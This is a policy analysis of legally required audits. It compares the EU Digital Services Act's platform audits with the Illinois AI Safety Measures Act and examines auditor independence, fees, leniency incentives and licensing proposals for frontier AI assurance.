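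## Laws that require AI and platform audits: the European Union and Illinois

METR and the other evaluators now working inside AI companies are there by invitation. A developer cannot cancel an audit that the law requires, though it can still look for a cheap one. The European Union already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require them of the largest AI developers from 2028. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees the two requirements as part of the same trend. The European audits therefore give some idea of what kind of audits AI developers will buy once the law requires them.

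### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to pay an outside organisation, at least once a year, to check whether they have met their duties under the act. These duties include handling reports of illegal content, explaining recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what users see), and assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as those to public health and fundamental rights.

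The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, places three main limits on the auditor:

- Other services. The auditor cannot have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so for a year afterwards.
- Tenure. The auditor cannot have audited the platform under Article 37 for more than ten years in a row.
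- Fees. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

The limit on other services covers only those related to the audit's subject, although Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes it as a ban on non-audit services in general. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Its examples of related services include advising on internal controls, training staff and testing content moderation for the platform's own use. The regulation expressly allows the firm that audits a platform's accounts to do the DSA audit too. That firm may also be able to sell the platform unrelated services, such as tax advice, so it can have much more income at stake than the DSA fee.

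The tenure limit will not force any auditor out until about 2034, and Article 37 does not require individual partners to rotate. The platform must check that an auditor is independent and competent before choosing it. No public body licenses auditors for this work.

For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with high but not absolute confidence. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to respond, and it can reject the auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons.

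Many of the duties are vague, and the Commission chose not to define them for auditors. Auditors base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. Zornetta quotes a critic who compared this to letting companies provide the "answer key" for their own homework. Large audit firms had also objected, telling the Commission that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make reports harder to compare and might weaken auditors' independence.

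### Who performed the first audits, and at what price

Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG performed 17 of the audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the busiest bias auditors in New York, audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* points out that many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited. For the second round, KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared reports on 21 platforms and two search engines.

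There appears to be no public record of what these audits cost. The Commission's rules call for the audit report to come with the contract between platform and auditor, including the resources allocated to the audit. That should help regulators see how much work the platform paid for, but the platform can leave confidential information out of the published version.

The only clear figure is the €58.2 million that the Commission charged the largest platforms for its own supervision (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*). Several platforms went to court over those fees. None of that money pays the auditors, so the figure doesn't show whether platforms have pushed audit fees down.

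### What the first auditors did not check

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) contains the most detailed criticism. Auditors sometimes gave no conclusion on the duties that mattered most. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating the company. KPMG did the same for six provisions in its audit of TikTok. Both firms argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen.

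The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Article 37 gives them some justification, because it allows an auditor to explain why it was "unable to audit" something. But a regulator's suspicion is normally a reason to check more, and EY could at least have reported what its own evidence showed, since it said Facebook had cooperated fully.

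Auditors were also reluctant to decide what the law meant. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used the legal text as its standard and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours, and counted users as breaking the rules "frequently" after seven violations in a year. Publishing these definitions is useful because outsiders can now dispute them. But Holznagel found no instance in which EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

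An auditor that only has to confirm that Meta follows its own definition needs less legal work and has fewer arguments with its client, so the audit can cost less without skipping any step in the contract.

The testing looked limited. The DSA requires platforms to confirm receipt of reports of illegal content. EY wrote that it had "inspected a submission" on Facebook and seen that a confirmation went out. If EY tested only one, it learned very little. If a platform failed to send confirmations for 2% of reports, one test would have a 2% chance of catching the failure, while 150 tests would have about a 95% chance. Software could submit the other 149 reports at almost no extra cost.

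Platforms regularly publish totals of their moderation decisions and send the individual decisions to a public database. Zornetta also notes that few auditors systematically compared the two, although software can run this kind of check on every record. Automation had made more checking affordable, but the audit rules did not require it.

The audits were weakest on algorithms, which is a bad sign for AI assurance. EY checked YouTube's recommender documentation and code against what YouTube tells the public, but said it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of first-round reports on social media platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, also found inconsistent methods and little technical depth.

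Zornetta reports that auditors still found material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures. Holznagel, looking across all the duties, saw few serious findings outside the audit of X. Both can be right, because checking a published number against company records is much easier than judging whether a recommender system harms public health. Low fees may have contributed to the gaps, but nobody has shown that they did. The contracts, the industry guidance and the lack of agreed standards explain most of what the critics found.

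### X changes its auditor

FTI, X's first auditor, ignored the industry guidance. It reached conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating, and it was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the management of systemic risks. It said X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but it did not provide one to FTI.

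X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, saying the Commission might interpret the law differently. X then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X.

Albert treats the switch as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The timing supports that reading, and AliExpress was the only other service among the original 19 to change auditors. But X may have had other reasons, such as price, and FTI was not always strict. It found that X gave outside researchers proper access to public data, although the Commission had provisionally accused X of failing to do so.

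Article 37 does not require a platform to explain why it has replaced an auditor or to let the old auditor respond, and this matters more than X's motive for the change. Other audit firms can see that the firm with the harshest findings lost its client after one round.

### What the Illinois Act requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) recounts that New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

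The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Each must also hire an auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

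The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework rules. It must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with frontier model safety experts, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the results.

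The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material departures
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
- the names of the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
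- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself and can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

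A developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. European fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue, or $30 million for the same company.

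These penalties should be enough to make well-known developers hire an auditor, but they do much less to make the audit thorough. Apollo Research is spending up to about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, an audit of that size would cost $1 million, the same as the maximum fine for skipping one. But a $100,000 audit would also avoid the fine unless the attorney general could show that it fell below the required standard. The attorney general would have to start from a report that the developer had redacted.

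### A safety plan that the developer writes

Illinois has a similar problem to the one that weakened the European audits. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer sets most of the standards within them. One company might promise to "use outside experts where appropriate", while another promises at least 30 person-weeks of outside testing before each major release. The vaguer promise is easier to keep and cheaper to audit. A developer under cost pressure therefore has a reason to promise less, and the auditor's role does not include judging whether the framework is too weak.

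One rule in the section could support a deeper audit. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Since the audit covers the whole section, an ambitious auditor could test whether a developer's safety claims were true, perhaps by asking an evaluator to repeat some of the tests behind them. A cheaper auditor could check only that the claims match the developer's own records. Both could plausibly claim to have audited compliance, and price competition will favour the second approach unless someone rules it out.

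The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for information about cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they slow the audit and leave fewer working papers for anyone who later wants to repeat it.

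### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not limit how long a firm or its partner in charge can audit the same client, and it does not say which other services the auditor may sell. It bans auditors from having a "financial interest" in the developer but does not define the term. Although a large consulting contract could arguably count, the ban more naturally means shares, loans and similar stakes, because the audit fee itself would break the rule if income from a client were enough. The report must disclose the conflicts of the people who worked on the audit, but the Act does not expressly require it to list what the rest of the firm earns from the developer.

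The Act does not require anyone to inspect the auditors' work or publish their fees. Its public-records exemptions mention unredacted reports and auditors' working papers held by officials, so its drafters expected that officials might sometimes obtain them. But the Act does not require the agency to examine them routinely. It penalizes developers but sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a careless report.

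The reference to generally accepted auditing standards may fill some of these gaps. A licensed accountant who follows the profession's standards must also follow its independence rules, and can lose the licence for breaking them. However, the Act does not require the auditor to be an accountant or specify whose standards count, so a start-up could claim to follow best practices that it wrote itself.

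Under the Act, Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if its requirements, including independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal scheme could then replace the state audits, whether it had better safeguards or the same gaps.

### Who will compete for the work

Trade groups opposed the audit requirement because they thought auditors were not ready. NetChoice (2026), which represents technology companies, told legislators that the auditing profession could not feasibly meet the mandate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to buy audits, endorsed the bill despite the risk that auditors would not be ready.

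No dedicated profession exists, as the opponents said. But the large accounting firms took on nearly all of Europe's platform audits, which had no settled methods either, and they will probably compete for the Illinois work too. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit* already advertises European audits as assurance that "makes each audit cycle easier". An audit can be easier for the client because it is better organised or because the auditor asks for less.

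Accountants have a plausible case for doing these audits. The Accounting Today opinion piece *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* argues that the profession already knows what independent verification needs, including access to records, standards set by someone else and consequences for a wrong opinion. The Korea Times opinion piece *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), by two founders of an AI assurance company, says the law calls for the kind of audit that large accounting firms already perform. The founders expect these firms to hire the technical staff they lack, but think it will be harder to fit that expertise into established audit methods.

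The Act forbids financial interests and does not mention research, so the same article overstates the rule when it argues that specialist evaluators are poorly placed because many have research relationships with developers. METR refuses developers' money, so it should qualify more easily than many firms. The better reason to doubt that evaluators will dominate is that their staff are already scarce and auditing a company's compliance with a long document is not what they do best.

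The Act lets auditors contract with experts, so an accounting firm could lead the audit and hire an evaluator for the technical parts. The European rules allow similar teams. Such a team would have the right skills, but the evaluator would be paid out of the accounting firm's budget. When a client demands a discount, the accounting firm can protect its margin by giving the evaluator two weeks instead of four. The published report must list the people involved, but it need not include how long each worked.

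Developers will have a strong position in these negotiations. Few companies meet the Act's thresholds, while many firms may want a famous first client in a market they expect to grow. A firm that already has the staff and software for European audits may bid little more than the cost of adding one client, as the Cohen Commission described in the 1970s. Low bids would be harmless if the firms had found a cheaper way to do the same work, but in Illinois neither the public nor the state will have the figures to tell whether they have.

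### The White House accord and the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposals

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves even more to the developers. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet its terms with assessments of very different quality.

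Desai's firm would benefit if the accord required accredited assurance, but the criticism still looks sound. Under the accord, a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them as an "independent" outsider. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work, but warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers.

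*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, before either the accord or the Illinois Act, offers the fullest set of recommendations. It recommends the lowest of its four levels of assurance as the baseline for frontier AI, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These levels would let buyers and regulators describe how deep an audit went. At present, a developer can say it passed an audit whether it paid for a shallow one or a deep one.

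They propose an "auditor of auditors" (an inspector like the PCAOB) and cooling-off periods for staff, which would fill two gaps in the Illinois Act. They also identify the right problem with fees when they call for new payment models, but they don't describe one that a legislator could copy.

### Licensing the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (a bill before the US House) and Connecticut's pilot scheme both rely on licensed independent verification organisations. Virginia has chosen to study whether the idea is feasible.

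Licensing would provide much of what Illinois lacks. It would keep out assessors with no relevant skills, so competent firms would not have to match their prices. The licensing body could require verifiers to run certain tests, report their fees and hours, or limit their other business with developers. It could update those conditions as automation changed the work, without a new statute. Most importantly, it could revoke a verifier's licence. In Illinois, an auditor that is not a licensed professional risks little more than a damaged reputation and a lawsuit.

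Licensing also requires the government to recognise a good verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A licensing body would face the same difficulty when judging verifiers' methods. If it set detailed requirements too early, it could lock in weak tests and exclude people with better ones.

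The more serious objection is that licensed verifiers would compete on leniency. Developers would typically still choose and pay them, and where there are five licensed firms, a developer can ask each how it would handle a doubtful case. New York's garages all held state licences, but they still passed more cars when they had rivals nearby.

The small number of developers makes this worse. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each worth $2 million in future profits. If it gives one client a harsh report, it may lose $2 million. If it is lenient and the government finds out, it loses its licence and the full $10 million. Leniency is then more profitable whenever the chance of losing the licence is below 20%, compared with about 1% for the auditor with 100 equal clients in the earlier example. If a harsh report would also drive away a second client, the verifier's threshold rises to 40%.

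A regulator would therefore have to check a large share of the work. Repeating one report in five, chosen at random, would barely reach the 20% threshold, and only if the regulator detected every lenient report in that sample and always revoked the licence. Regulators rarely do either, and a shrinking budget like the PCAOB's would make the threshold even harder to reach.

This objection applies more to letting developers choose among licensed verifiers than to licensing itself. If a public body chose the verifier, even if not at random, verifiers could no longer win business by writing lenient reports. Licences would still be useful because the public body would need a list of qualified firms. If licences are added to the client-pays model, they mainly protect against incompetence. They protect against leniency only as far as inspectors make the threat of losing a licence believable.

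### Safeguards in the laws and proposals

The table compares the main safeguards. The licensing entries show what a licence could add in principle, since the details will differ between schemes. A dash means the safeguard is not among the main terms described above.

| Safeguard | EU platform audits | Illinois Act | Licensed verifiers | White House accord | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
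| Licence or accreditation for assessors | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, and revocable |
| Limits on other services | Related services only, for a year before and after | No | Possible condition | Undefined | — |
| Limit on tenure | 10 years | No | Possible condition | Undefined | — |
| No fees tied to results | Yes | Yes | Possible condition | Undefined | — |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Declaration of interests | For people working on the audit | Possible condition | Undefined | — |
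| Cooling-off periods for staff | No | No | Possible condition | Undefined | Yes |
| Inspection of assessors' work | No dedicated inspector | No | Possible | No | Yes |
| Published audit fees | Not required by Article 37 | No | Possible condition | — | — |
| Assessor chosen or paid by someone other than the developer or platform | No | No | Usually not | No | Calls for new payment models |

The European and Illinois laws have copied the safeguards from financial audit that cost governments least. Banning fees tied to results takes one sentence in a statute, while inspecting auditors requires a budget and skilled staff every year. American rules on company audits include both, and evidence from those audits suggests that inspection does more to stop auditors from accepting fees too low to cover the work.

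The European Commission already charges platforms for its supervision, and the Illinois agency must recover the cost of administering the Act from large developers in proportionate shares. Lawmakers could extend either charge to fund a small team that repeats part of each audit. Illinois has so few developers to cover that a handful of inspectors could look at every audit every year. Lawmakers could also require each auditor to report its fee, its hours and the checks it left to software, so that the state could see whether a cheaper audit had involved less checking.
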